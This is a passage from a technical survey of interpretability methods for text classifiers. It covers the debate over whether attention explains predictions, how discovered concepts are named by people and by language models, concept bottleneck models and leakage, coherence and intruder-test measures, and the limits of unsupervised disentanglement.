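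In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the first result but reject the conclusion drawn from the second. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned along with the rest of the network, so replacing the weights by hand for each text does not produce another model that would compute those weights itself. They also distinguish between *an* explanation and *the* explanation. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many combinations of weights will give the same result. The existence of these alternatives does not show that the network's own weights misrepresent what it did.

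They propose several tests of their own. One sets all attention weights to the same value and retrains the network. In separating business from world news, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they dropped this dataset from the debate because, they argued, attention cannot explain a prediction that does not need it. For film reviews, the score fell from 0.902 to 0.879.

Another test gives the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too.

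| Weights given to the simpler network | F1 score, film reviews |
|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.888 |
| Learned by the original recurrent network | 0.905 |
| Learned by a network trained to attend differently | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped most. Alternative weights, taken from a network trained to make nearly the same predictions with attention as different as possible, did worse than no weighting. On one medical task, however, the alternative weights did as well as the original ones (0.932 and 0.931).

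The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both accept that attention often disagrees with other measures of importance, and neither shows that a word with a high weight caused the prediction. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, instead asked whether attention helps people to trust and rely on a model, using tasks on which it does agree with other importance measures. They conclude from experiments with people that it still cannot serve as an explanation.

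### When attention is the concept layer

The dispute concerns weights on words, but the Abstraction-Aggregation Network also uses attention to score concepts, and these importance scores can mislead. Suppose the head is linear, and the output of unit 1 alone would give a Sports score of 1 while the output of unit 2 alone would give 4. With second-layer weights of 0.6 and 0.4, unit 1 contributes 0.6 to the Sports score and unit 2 contributes 1.6, yet the importance formula ranks unit 1 first. If each output alone gave a Sports score of 3, the total would be 3 whatever the attention weights, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.4 would not affect it.

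The second case may be common. In a sports article, the activations for the names of players, teams and places all carry context from the same text, so each unit's output may point towards Sports by itself. Jain and Wallace's results with different encoders are consistent with this concern, because attention agreed better with gradients when activations carried no context. They did not test BERT, but BERT also mixes information across positions.

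Shi and colleagues expect totals over the whole corpus to be more robust than the heat map of a single text, which they consider fragile. Totals average out accidents in individual texts but don't remove a systematic gap between the attention a unit receives and its effect on the output. The test with equal weights would be easy to adapt by fixing every β at 0.1, retraining the network and seeing whether accuracy falls. Shi and colleagues report no such test, but the news result of Wiegreffe and Pinter suggests that accuracy might fall very little.

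In ECO-Concept, concepts are tied more closely to predictions than to words, because the head receives only the totals t_m. Doubling a total doubles that concept's contribution to every class score. But shuffling a slot's weights on "the plot drags" from 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6 would leave the total at 1.4 and the prediction unchanged. By Jain and Wallace's standard, the highlighted words therefore do not explain the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter would presumably reply that the model computed the total from the original weights, and that training on readable highlights shaped those weights.

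### Explaining a new model

All four designs explain the classifier they are part of, not one already in use. Suppose an analyst with a BERT classifier for film reviews trained an Abstraction-Aggregation Network on the same data. The two models could have accuracies of 92.60% and 92.14% and still disagree on as many as 15% of the reviews. The network's concepts would then be poor evidence about the BERT classifier, even on reviews where both models give the same label.

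A possible compromise is to use the existing classifier as the teacher in ConRAT's teacher term, so that the new model learns to reproduce its outputs. Antognini and Faltings use the term only to improve accuracy. In their five-concept version, accuracy was 89.6% with a teacher and 86.5% without one. The new model might copy most of the existing classifier's labels, but it could still base them on different words.

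## Naming discovered concepts, and letting a language model propose them

Shi and colleagues named their attention units themselves by reading lists of keywords. Most discovery methods need a similar step because they produce clusters or concept vectors without names, and the name is often all that a reader sees. Either people or a language model can choose the names. Other methods have a language model propose named concepts first, then train a classifier to predict from them.

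### How people name clusters

ConceptX, the annotation tool that Alam and colleagues built, shows each cluster as a word cloud in which more frequent words are larger. Annotators can also read the sentences the words came from and look words up on Google. They decide whether the cluster is a meaningful concept and whether it would still be meaningful if merged with a neighbouring cluster. Six linguists used the tool to label BERT's clusters.

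The instructions in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* allow three answers: yes, no, and "don't know or can't judge". After a yes, the annotator writes a name that runs from general to specific, such as "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey". A cluster can have several names. For example, a cluster of German footballers' first names that all begin a sentence would get separate names for German origin, football, first names and sentence position. The annotators started without a list of names, and the names they settled on in one round became options in the next. This keeps the vocabulary consistent, but it may encourage annotators to fit a cluster into an existing category.

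On whether a cluster was meaningful, each annotator matched the consolidated decision in about 92% of cases. The kappa of 0.61 looks much lower because it corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Most clusters received a yes, so people who mostly said yes would often agree by chance. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 79%. For merging neighbours, raw agreement was only 82%, but kappa was slightly higher (0.64) because the answers were less one-sided.

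Both figures concern yes-or-no questions and don't show whether two linguists would independently choose the same name. Participants in the ACE study often chose different words for the same image concept.

The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the annotated clusters and used it to assign the clusters' names to words in 2 million more sentences. Its precision on held-out data was 75%, so they kept only assignments with a confidence above 0.97. This left 997,195 labelled words, or about 5,700 per name, so one poorly chosen name can affect thousands of examples.

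### Labels from known categories

ConceptX suggests labels automatically. Software tags the words in a cluster with known linguistic categories, such as parts of speech, and labels the cluster with a tag when enough of them share it. The BERT study set this threshold at 90%, so a cluster of 200 words with 184 adverbs (92%) would be labelled "adverb", while one with 176 (88%) would get no label.

Merging the parts of speech into nine broad groups raised the share of matching clusters in BERT's final layer from 30% to 50%, but broad labels are also less informative. Even the finer tags can be too broad. BERT had separate clusters for percentages and sums of money, but both received the tag "cardinal number", so an annotator who accepted the suggested tag without reading the sentences would miss the difference.

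### Asking a language model for the name

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, used ChatGPT to label clusters of words. Their prompt contains only the words in a cluster, without the sentences they came from. People judged 90.7% of the labels acceptable and 75.1% of those accurate, or about 68% of all labels. Leaving out the sentences probably made the labels less accurate. For instance, it's impossible to tell from a list of decimal numbers alone whether they were percentages or prices.

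Semantic names, which describe meaning, made up 85.5% of ChatGPT's labels and 68.4% of the human ones. ChatGPT also named 21 of the 26 clusters that people had found uninterpretable. It may have recognised connections that the annotators lacked the knowledge to see, such as surnames from one sports team, or it may have invented themes for unrelated words. Asking it to name random groups of words would help to distinguish these explanations. If it named most of those too, the 21 names would be little evidence that the clusters have real themes.

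Content filters also stopped ChatGPT from labelling some clusters. This is a serious drawback for anyone studying a hate-speech classifier, because clusters of slurs may be among those that most influence its predictions.

The wording of the prompt can push a model towards finding a theme. Yu and colleagues ask the model whether a cluster's texts share any relation with the review being explained, but then ask it to summarise "the most prominent relation", which assumes that one exists. Sun and colleagues' prompt for ECO-Concept explicitly lets the model answer that it finds none.

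### Scoring a name by what it predicts

A good name should allow someone to predict where a concept will be active. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a score in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 first receives texts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes an explanation. It then receives only the explanation and a text, and predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the actual activations a_t and the predicted ones s_t:

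ρ = Σ(a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[Σ(a_t − ā)² · Σ(s_t − s̄)²],

where ā and s̄ are averages. In the following made-up example, two explanations compete for the same neuron.

| Word | Actual activation | Predicted from "film plots" | Predicted from "criticism" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "plot" | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| "drags" | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| "badly" | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Correlation | | −0.23 | 0.97 |

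"Criticism" wins easily, although its predictions are on a different scale, because correlation ignores scale.

Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model that generates text. Just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated ideas, so the low success rate may reflect the neurons as much as the explanations. High scores also need careful interpretation, since Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks can be almost as easy to describe as features from trained ones.

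*Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh et al., 2023) introduces Summarize and Score, a method that works on any module that turns a text into a number, such as a concept score. A language model summarises the phrases that produce the strongest responses, and this summary serves as the explanation. To test it, the model writes new texts that fit the explanation, which scores well if the module responds more strongly to these than to other texts. For a concept named "complaints about the plot", the model would write new complaints, and a weak response would suggest that the name is too broad or wrong. On artificial modules whose correct explanation was known, the method often recovered it.

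Real classifiers have no such answer key. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) reports that many studies use predefined concepts, for example from Wikipedia categories or labelled datasets, as the ground truth. This makes descriptions easy to grade but only tests them on concepts people had already thought of.

### Starting from the names

In a concept bottleneck model, the classifier first predicts a set of named concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The original versions needed people to list and label the concepts. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) introduced Text Bottleneck Models, which use GPT-4 to do both.

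1. GPT-4 proposes a concept that might help with the classification task.
2. It scores every text for that concept.
3. A linear layer learns to predict the class from all the scores so far.
4. GPT-4 looks at texts that the linear layer misclassifies and proposes another concept.

In tests on 12 datasets, the method performed about as well as a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier and GPT-4 prompted with a few examples, but worse than a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Every concept has a readable definition from the start. But the scores reflect how GPT-4 interprets a text, so they can't explain a BERT classifier that is already in use. GPT-4 must also score each new text, which is expensive.

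Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, start with a list of concepts chosen by people and ask ChatGPT to add more. For film reviews, it added concepts such as "Soundtrack". ChatGPT also labels the texts for these concepts. The researchers can check its labels against human ones for the original concepts, but not for "Soundtrack", which nobody has labelled by hand.

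*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach on a far larger scale. Its system, Atlas, annotated a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens with more than 33,000 concepts. It tags short spans of sampled documents, merges the tags into a standard library, and trains an annotator to apply that library to any text. The researchers also ran a study with people to check that the concepts were "human-meaningful rather than merely LLM-fluent".

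### Adding concepts until they suffice

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) presents CT-CBM, a method that starts from an existing classifier, keeps its encoder frozen and replaces its head. It uses Gemma-2-9B, a comparatively small language model, in place of ChatGPT.

1. **Build a list of candidates.** Gemma lists the main topics of each text in a few words. The method clusters these phrases by meaning, and Gemma names each cluster from the 15 phrases nearest its centre. "Demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature", for example, end up under "supernatural entities".
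2. **Score the candidates.** Each concept gets one score for its importance to the original classifier and another for how easily a linear rule can detect it. The method multiplies the two.
3. **Choose a starting set.** The method groups concepts that tend to occur in the same texts and picks high scorers from different groups until at least 99% of the training texts contain a chosen concept.
4. **Train, compare and extend.** It trains one model that predicts from the concepts alone and another with an extra, uninterpretable connection. If the first falls too far behind, the method adds more concepts and repeats the step.

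The scores in step 2 use a concept vector v_c, the average activation of texts that contain concept c minus the average of those that don't. Importance is the average size of v_c · IG(x), where IG(x) holds the integrated-gradients score of each dimension of the activation h(x). To measure detectability, the method computes v_c · h(x) for every text, marks the concept as present in the upper half, and calculates the F1 score against Gemma's labels.

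This rule favours common concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in 10% of texts, and those texts all rank at the top. The rule still marks 50% of texts as positive, so precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.33. A concept in 40% of texts could reach 0.89. A rare concept therefore needs much higher importance to make the list, even when the classifier's activations represent it perfectly.

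The method stops when the concepts-only model reaches 95% of the other model's performance. This standard is looser than it may appear. In a two-class task where the other model is 90% accurate, the concepts-only model would need to be only 85.5% accurate, which is 89% of the other model's gain over guessing.

The table shows results for BERT. Bhan and colleagues trained CT-CBM on two sets of concept labels, their own and a set they produced by running Tan and colleagues' C3M procedure with Gemma instead of ChatGPT. The accuracies and the numbers of concepts are for the C3M labels.

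| Dataset | Original accuracy | CT-CBM accuracy | Concepts | Concept F1, C3M labels | Concept F1, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.6% | 12 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.4% | 99.5% | 18 | 92.9 | 81.1 |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 92.7% | 14 | 84.5 | 50.4 |

CT-CBM needs far fewer concepts than C3M, which used 41 to 68 on these datasets and detected them less accurately (F1 scores of 69 to 80). A reader can take in 12 concepts much more easily than 41. But the best detection results depend on the C3M labels, and the concepts CT-CBM discovers are harder to detect. On AG News, C3M scored slightly higher with CT-CBM's labels than CT-CBM did (54.8 against 52.1).

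The better labels also require more computation. C3M needs a judgement on every concept in every text, or 164,000 judgements for 4,000 training texts and 41 concepts, while CT-CBM needs about one request per text. In both cases, the F1 score measures agreement with Gemma's labels, not whether people would agree with those labels.

The new model can also behave quite differently from the original. On medical abstracts, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 56.7%. With a classifier built on Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on AG News rose from 85.7% to 91.1%. Even this gain means the two models label at least 5.4% of the texts differently, so the concepts do not fully explain the original.

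### When information leaks past the concepts

A bottleneck is supposed to restrict the head to the named concepts. Leakage occurs when the concept scores carry other information that helps predict the class. Suppose a film-review model counts "music" as present above a score of 0.5. Among reviews that never mention music, it could give negative reviews a score of 0.1 and positive reviews 0.3. If the head multiplies this score by 20, the difference changes the class score by 4 points, although the explanation lists music as absent in both cases.

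The extra connection in CT-CBM is meant to reduce this. Its training loss is

L = λ · CE(B(h(x)), z) + CE(A(B(h(x))) + R(h(x)), y),

where CE is the cross-entropy error, B computes the concept scores, z contains Gemma's concept labels, A is the linear head and y is the true class. R is the extra connection, which runs directly from the activation to the class. Information that the concepts lack can pass through R, so training puts less pressure on B to hide it in the concept scores. The comparison with and without R also tells the method when to stop, and the finished model leaves R out.

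The concept scores are still continuous numbers and can carry more than presence or absence, so Bhan and colleagues go too far when they write that all decisions then depend solely on understandable concepts. Some of their own results suggest that leakage remains. With CT-CBM's own labels, the model classified 91.1% of AG News articles correctly even though its concept F1 score was only 52.1. When they replaced the importance scores with random numbers, accuracy on AG News still averaged 90.5% over ten runs. Either many different sets of about a dozen concepts describe the four news classes equally well, or the concept scores contain information that the concept names don't convey. Rounding the concept scores to zeros and ones, which EDUCE does by design, would help tell these explanations apart.

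The random scores affected concept detection on two of the three datasets. The F1 score fell from 84.5 to 71.9 on film genres but hardly changed on AG News (74.5 to 73.9).

In one example from the paper, changing "Pfizer" to "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" to "AI" sensibly moved an article from Business to Sci/Tech. The model's concepts moved from "Financial terms" to "Security and identification methods", which is odd because neither new word has much to do with security. Bhan and colleagues present this as a deeper explanation than the words alone provide, but a reader who saw only the concepts would be misled about what changed.

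The head responds to the concept scores. Correcting the scores by hand raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.8% on AG News, after four corrections, and from 92.7% to 94.0% on film genres.

### A meaning that depends on the dataset

Automatic discovery removes the hand-picked concept set, but the person or model that names a concept still works from a small selection of examples, which can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of sentences through BERT and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in the final layer. These sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but with a different dataset, the same neuron appeared to represent something else.

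They trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to common text collections, each of which covers only a small part of the sentences English allows. Suppose, for example, that one dimension of the activation tracks mentions of music, another tracks mentions of late delivery, and a concept vector points along (0.6, 0.8). Film reviews don't mention delivery, so the highest-scoring ones all discuss music, such as a review at (3, 0) with a score of 1.8. In product reviews, the highest-scoring texts all complain about late delivery, such as one at (0, 3) with a score of 2.4. An analyst who read only the film reviews would name the concept "music", while one who read only the product reviews would name it "late delivery", and both would have consistent examples to support the name.

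Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish directions that have one meaning throughout activation space from those whose meaning holds only in a small region or within one dataset, and they advise researchers to test several datasets. Held-out examples from the same dataset can expose a name that happened to fit the ten texts the analyst read, but they are not enough here, because every held-out film review would confirm "music". Researchers can also vary the texts by rewording or translating them. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests automatic labels across languages, scripts and rewordings.

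How much this matters depends on where the classifier will be used. "Music" may be a good name if the model only receives film reviews. The analyst should then state that the name applies to film reviews, and check the name again before using the model on other text.

Looking only at the strongest activations creates a similar problem within a single dataset. In Kerrigan and colleagues' news classifier, for example, the weaker activations of the "nuclear weapons" feature had a broader theme. Sampling texts from the whole range of scores, including texts that fit the name but don't activate the concept, shows more accurately what the concept covers.

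### What the namer expects

The instructions annotators receive affect how they name concepts. The BERT annotators had to consider semantics first, so the names they chose may make the model seem to organise words by meaning more than it does.

Knowing the class can have a similar effect. Jourdan and colleagues, for instance, knew each concept's class when they named it. Someone who expects a complaint will probably read an ambiguous excerpt as one. Hiding the class from the namer would remove this expectation, and having several people name the same concept independently would show how much the name depends on who chooses it.

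A language model draws on associations from its own training when it proposes concepts. "Soundtrack" is a sensible topic for a film review, but ChatGPT could have suggested it without any evidence that a particular classifier uses references to music. Bhan and colleagues also warn that biases in the training data could produce harmful concepts.

The examples in a prompt can also affect the names a model gives to clusters. Bhan and colleagues' prompt for Gemma pairs the list "piano", "guitar", "saxophone", "violin", "cheyenne" and "drum" with the answer "musical instrument". Cheyenne is not an instrument, so the example teaches Gemma to ignore words that don't fit. This helps with clusters that contain a few stray words, but it also gives incoherent clusters names that make them look coherent.

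Explain-then-predict scoring may not catch such errors if the same model does both steps. If GPT-4 uses "criticism" unusually broadly in its explanation, it will read the word the same way when it predicts activations, and the explanation will score well. A person who reads the word more narrowly would make worse predictions. Having a different model predict the activations would help, and having people predict them would directly test whether readers understand the name as intended.

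### Which concepts reach the reader

Even accurate names can mislead readers if researchers publish only the best ones. Suppose an algorithm returns 1,000 clusters with no real meaning, and each has a 1% chance of looking coherent by accident. About ten will look coherent, enough to fill a figure in a paper.

The BERT study avoided this by choosing clusters at random and reporting how many the annotators could not interpret. An analyst with 20 concepts could publish all of them with their importance scores, writing "no clear meaning" where no name fits. Omitting the unnamed concepts would be especially misleading if they had high scores, like the third concept Yeh and colleagues found for film reviews, which was hard to interpret.

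## Why concepts found in text often lack a clear meaning

Some discovered concepts have no good name because their examples have no idea in common. To find out how often this happens, researchers need a measure of meaning that doesn't depend on one reader's impression. Several of the measures they use come from topic modelling, an older technique that groups the words in a collection of documents into themes.

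### The intruder test

A topic model gives each word a probability in every topic, and readers usually see only the most probable words. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test of whether those words belong together. Participants see a topic's five most probable words shuffled with one intruder, and pick the word that doesn't fit. Most people pick "apple" from "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow". With "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", they can only guess. The intruder is improbable in the topic being tested but probable in another, so participants can't identify it just by picking the rarest word.

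A topic's score is the share of participants who find the intruder. Eight people did each task, so a topic scores 0.75 if six of them find it, while guessing would give about 0.17. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that usually predicted unseen text best did worst on the intruder test. A good statistical fit therefore doesn't guarantee meaningful topics, and a complete set of concepts can be unreadable in the same way.

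The score also depends on what counts as meaning. Chang and colleagues told participants to judge words by their meaning and ignore grammar and spelling. A group of words that begin with "anti" would probably fail under these instructions, but the annotators of BERT's clusters could accept it.

A list of words also leaves out the context that a classifier responds to. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore use excerpts of 32 tokens. Four of the five excerpts activate a sparse autoencoder feature, with the activating tokens highlighted, and the fifth, the intruder, does not. On 56 features from a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. The participants were the researchers themselves, so people less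 familiar with such features might do worse.

Paulo and Belrose consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell which texts activate it, even if that person can't put the idea into words. A feature that is hard to describe in this way could be rejected if features are scored by written explanations.

### How well automatic measures match human judgement

Human tests are slow, so researchers often use topic coherence, which scores a list of words by how often they occur near each other in a large reference corpus. The basic quantity is normalised pointwise mutual information:

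NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] / −log P(a, b),

where P(a, b) is the share of text windows that contain both words. NPMI is 1 if the words always occur together and 0 if they occur independently. Suppose "plot" and "dull" each appear in 1% of windows and appear together in 0.1%, ten times as often as chance would predict. Their NPMI is log 10 / log 1,000, or about 0.33.

*Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures* (Röder, Both and Hinneburg, 2015) introduced C_V, a score based on NPMI. Each word gets a vector of its NPMI values with every word on the list, including itself. C_V is the average cosine similarity between each vector and the sum of all the vectors. Comparing vectors helps detect related words that rarely occur together but occur near the same other words, such as two competing car brands that both occur near "road" and "speed".

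In the following made-up example, related words have an NPMI of 0.5 and unrelated words have 0.

| Words | C_V |
|---|---|
| "drags", "dull", "boring" | 0.94 |
| "drags", "dull", "nba" | 0.71 |
| "drags", "nba", "piano" | 0.58 |

Unrelated words still score above 0, as the last row shows. By the same arithmetic, ten unrelated words score 1/√10, or about 0.32. Among 200 topics from Wikipedia, Röder and colleagues report a score of 0.83 for a topic that begins with "guitar", "album", "track", "bass" and "drum", and 0.34 for one that begins with "part", "form", "become", "history" and "change".

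To measure how readable a language model's concept is, Li and colleagues collect the input words that most activate it and nearby words whose removal changes the activation. Their best measure is the average cosine similarity between these words' embeddings (vectors from a separate model). They also measure output readability, the similarity among the words that the model becomes more likely to produce when the concept is active. A classifier produces only class labels, so only the measures based on input words apply to it directly.

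| Measure | What people did | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| C_V (Röder and colleagues) | Rated topics | 0.73 on average, 0.54–0.86 across six datasets |
| Embedding similarity of words (Li and colleagues) | Rated concepts from 1 to 5 | 0.70 for input, 0.80 for output |
| Language model explains, then predicts (Li and colleagues) | The same | 0.67 for input, 0.12 for output |
| Language model finds the intruder (Paulo and Belrose) | The same intruder test | 0.85 |
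| Embedding similarity of excerpts (Paulo and Belrose) | The intruder test | 0.48 |

The studies used different concepts and human tasks, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the two embedding measures differ because Li and colleagues compare the words that matter, whereas Paulo and Belrose compare whole excerpts with a small embedding model that probably doesn't use the highlighting. Repeating the explain-then-predict score on the same concepts gave results that varied too much to meet Li and colleagues' standard of reliability.

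A measure that matches human ratings in one study may stop doing so when researchers optimise for it. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) examined forty papers on neural topic models. All of them claimed more coherent topics, but none had tested this systematically with people. When Hoyle and colleagues ran human tests, people's judgements did not support the view that the models with the best automatic coherence scores were better. They suspect that neural topic models use word vectors that already contain the co-occurrence patterns that raise coherence scores.

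### Four methods on seven datasets

Sun and colleagues ran a larger comparison of whether concepts in text classifiers have a clear meaning. They extracted 20 concepts per dataset with each of four methods: COCKATIEL, ConceptSHAP (from Yeh and colleagues), their own ECO-Concept, and ProtoTEx, a self-explaining classifier that compares texts with learned prototypes. All four used RoBERTa as the encoder. They used a language model to judge, from each concept's strongest examples, whether the concept had an identifiable meaning. People then took an intruder test with four highlighted examples, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

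The first figure in the table is the share of concepts with an identifiable meaning, and the second is people's accuracy on the intruder test.

| Dataset | COCKATIEL | ConceptSHAP | ProtoTEx | ECO-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 50% / 67% | 25% / 55% | 45% / 50% | 60% / 77% |
| Beer reviews | 55% / 63% | 35% / 48% | 20% / 50% | 85% / 75% |
| Hotel reviews | 60% / 67% | 65% / 48% | 40% / 48% | 75% / 77% |
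| Film reviews | 35% / 83% | 40% / 63% | 25% / 68% | 65% / 90% |
| News topics | 65% / 77% | 35% / 68% | 40% / 75% | 70% / 90% |
| Real and fake news on Twitter | 50% / 85% | 80% / 85% | 45% / 73% | 60% / 87% |
| Purpose of scientific citations | 35% / 68% | 40% / 43% | 45% / 35% | 60% / 70% |
| Average | 50% / 73% | 46% / 59% | 37% / 57% | 68% / 81% |

On average, more than half of the concepts found by the three older methods had no identifiable meaning. The concepts' coherence was also modest, with C_V scores of 0.32 to 0.55 for the ten strongest words. ConceptSHAP scored 0.32 on film reviews, which is what ten unrelated words would score, but this comparison is only rough because C_V depends on the reference corpus.

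The shares may favour ECO-Concept, because its training used feedback from a language model and the same summary prompt then produced the interpretations of all four methods' concepts. The intruder test largely addresses this concern, since it relied on people, covered every concept, and put ECO-Concept first on all seven datasets. However, each accuracy is consistent with 60 answers (three people each judging 20 concepts), so the leads on Twitter and on citations amount to only one answer each.

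An experiment on ECO-Concept's other loss terms apparently used the model as it was before the feedback phase. The language model already found a meaning in 55–70% of that model's concepts, or 62% on average, so feedback seems to account for only a small part of the lead.

The human tests give less support to the percentages themselves. Across the 28 combinations of method and dataset, the share of concepts that the language model judged meaningful has a correlation of about 0.49 with people's accuracy at finding the intruder, or 0.30 without ECO-Concept. COCKATIEL's film-review concepts are the clearest mismatch. If people had always found the intruder for the 35% of concepts judged meaningful and guessed on the rest, their accuracy would have been about 51%, but it was 83%. For ConceptSHAP on hotel reviews, the same calculation gives 74%, but people's accuracy was 48%. The language model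 may have missed themes in COCKATIEL's concepts and found themes in ConceptSHAP's that weren't there.

Sun and colleagues also asked people how much they agreed with the language model's summaries. The average rating was between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5, depending on the dataset. But these people judged only ECO-Concept's concepts, so their ratings don't show whether the model judged the other methods' concepts fairly.

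### No natural segments, and context in every vector

Part of the difficulty is that text, unlike an image, has no obvious segments. People found the intruder among six options 99% of the time for ACE's image concepts, while the best result for text in the table is 90% with only four options. The methods and participants also differed, so this comparison doesn't show how much segments matter. Sun and colleagues suggest that using shorter sentences made COCKATIEL's concepts more coherent than theirs on hotel reviews, but the difference in C_V was only 0.01. A better test would show people the same concepts as phrases, clauses or whole sentences.

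Even a well-chosen segment may not contain what activated the concept. Yeh and colleagues suggest matching the segments to the receptive field, the part of the input that can affect an activation, but in BERT that is the whole text. A concept could therefore respond to "Tuesday" in one review, "popcorn" in another and "the" in a third because all three reviews criticize the plot. Someone who saw only those three words would call the concept meaningless.

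The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect. Kerrigan and colleagues' snippets did not always reproduce an activation on their own. When Sun and colleagues trained ECO-Concept for longer with only the loss terms that compare vectors, the concepts on some datasets became less meaningful. If closeness between vectors matched what readers see as similarity, the extra training should have made them more meaningful.

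### Punctuation, class labels and duplicates

**Punctuation and function words.** Topic models look more readable partly because researchers delete words that would make the word lists harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues removed very common words, rare words and proper nouns. Hoyle and colleagues also removed any word appearing in more than 90% of documents. The BERT study dropped function words before clustering, so its figure of 87% meaningful clusters excludes them.

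A classifier still processes these tokens, and a concept can group them together, as two of the three meaningless units in Shi and colleagues' network did. C_V can't score such concepts properly because Röder and colleagues removed function words from the reference corpus before counting.

**Concepts that restate the class.** A classifier is trained to separate the classes, so its later layers may retain little other information. Concepts found there can simply restate the class, as COCKATIEL's "the worst movie" does. They should still do well on every measure in this section, because words of praise, for example, resemble each other and occur together.

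Tone could also help people in an intruder test. If three excerpts praise a film and the fourth condemns it, a reader can pick the fourth without finding any other idea in the first three. This might explain part of COCKATIEL's 83% on film reviews, but probably not all of it, because people did much worse on beer and hotel reviews, which are also full of praise and complaint. Taking the intruder from another concept of the same class would remove this clue.

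A method can also find the same idea several times. On Twitter, the language model classified 80% of ConceptSHAP's concepts as meaningful but only 30% as distinct from the others. On beer reviews, the figures were 35% and 15%. Requesting more concepts can make this worse. When Sun and colleagues tried ECO-Concept with 10 to 50 concepts, both the meaningful share and the distinct share fell once the number exceeded 20.

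Duplicates can also be hard to interpret individually. *DECODE* (2026) calls it "incoherent splitting" when features divide one concept along an arbitrary boundary. For example, two features might each respond to some mathematical terms, with no discernible reason for the split. A reader could recognise "mathematics" in both but not predict which feature a new term would activate.

The intruder test may then give a low score to a clear concept, because an intruder taken from a near-duplicate concept will fit in with the other examples. Chang and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why their correlated topic model, whose topics are often closely related, did poorly.

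### What unsupervised learning cannot decide

Better segments and fewer duplicates would still leave a more basic problem. Some methods try to recover the separate factors behind a dataset, such as the shape and position of an object in a picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the data alone cannot identify these factors.

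In the theorem, independent factors z₁, …, z_d generate the data, with d > 1 and density p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j.

The second condition means that every new factor depends on every old one. A model that starts from f(z) can generate exactly the same data as one that starts from z, so no method can identify the original factors from the data alone.

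Suppose that two independent, normally distributed factors determine how much a review complains about the plot (p) and about the acting (a), each with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

u = (p + a)/√2 and v = (p − a)/√2.

The factors u and v are also independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. We can recover p as (u + v)/√2 and a as (u − v)/√2, so u and v produce the same reviews. Reviews alone, however many we collect, can't show that p and a are the factors a person would name. The theorem also covers other continuous distributions, because we can convert each factor to a normal one, mix the factors as above, and convert them back.

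Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be done in practice. Real data have structure, and a method can succeed if its built-in assumptions match that structure. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods, six strengths of the main setting and 50 random seeds. Seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of success don't always agree on which models separate the factors.

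Concept discovery in a classifier is partly supervised, because class labels shaped the activations. Yeh and colleagues cite the theorem and note that their method gets indirect supervision from the classifier. This supervision helps only where the classifier treats the factors differently. If the class score depends only on p + a, the labels provide no basis for separating complaints about the plot from complaints about the acting.

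Discovery methods therefore rely on further assumptions, and whether these lead to readable concepts depends on the texts. One such assumption is sparsity, which means that each text should activate few concepts. A review that complains only about the plot has (p, a) = (1, 0), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) in terms of u and v. This review needs one active concept with p and a but two with u and v, so sparsity favours the separate concepts. A review that complains equally about the plot and the acting has (p, a) = (1, 1), which becomes (1.41, 0), so sparsity favours the mixture. If most reviewers who dislike the plot also dislike the acting, a sparse method will probably find a concept for complaints in general, which hardly differs from the negative label.

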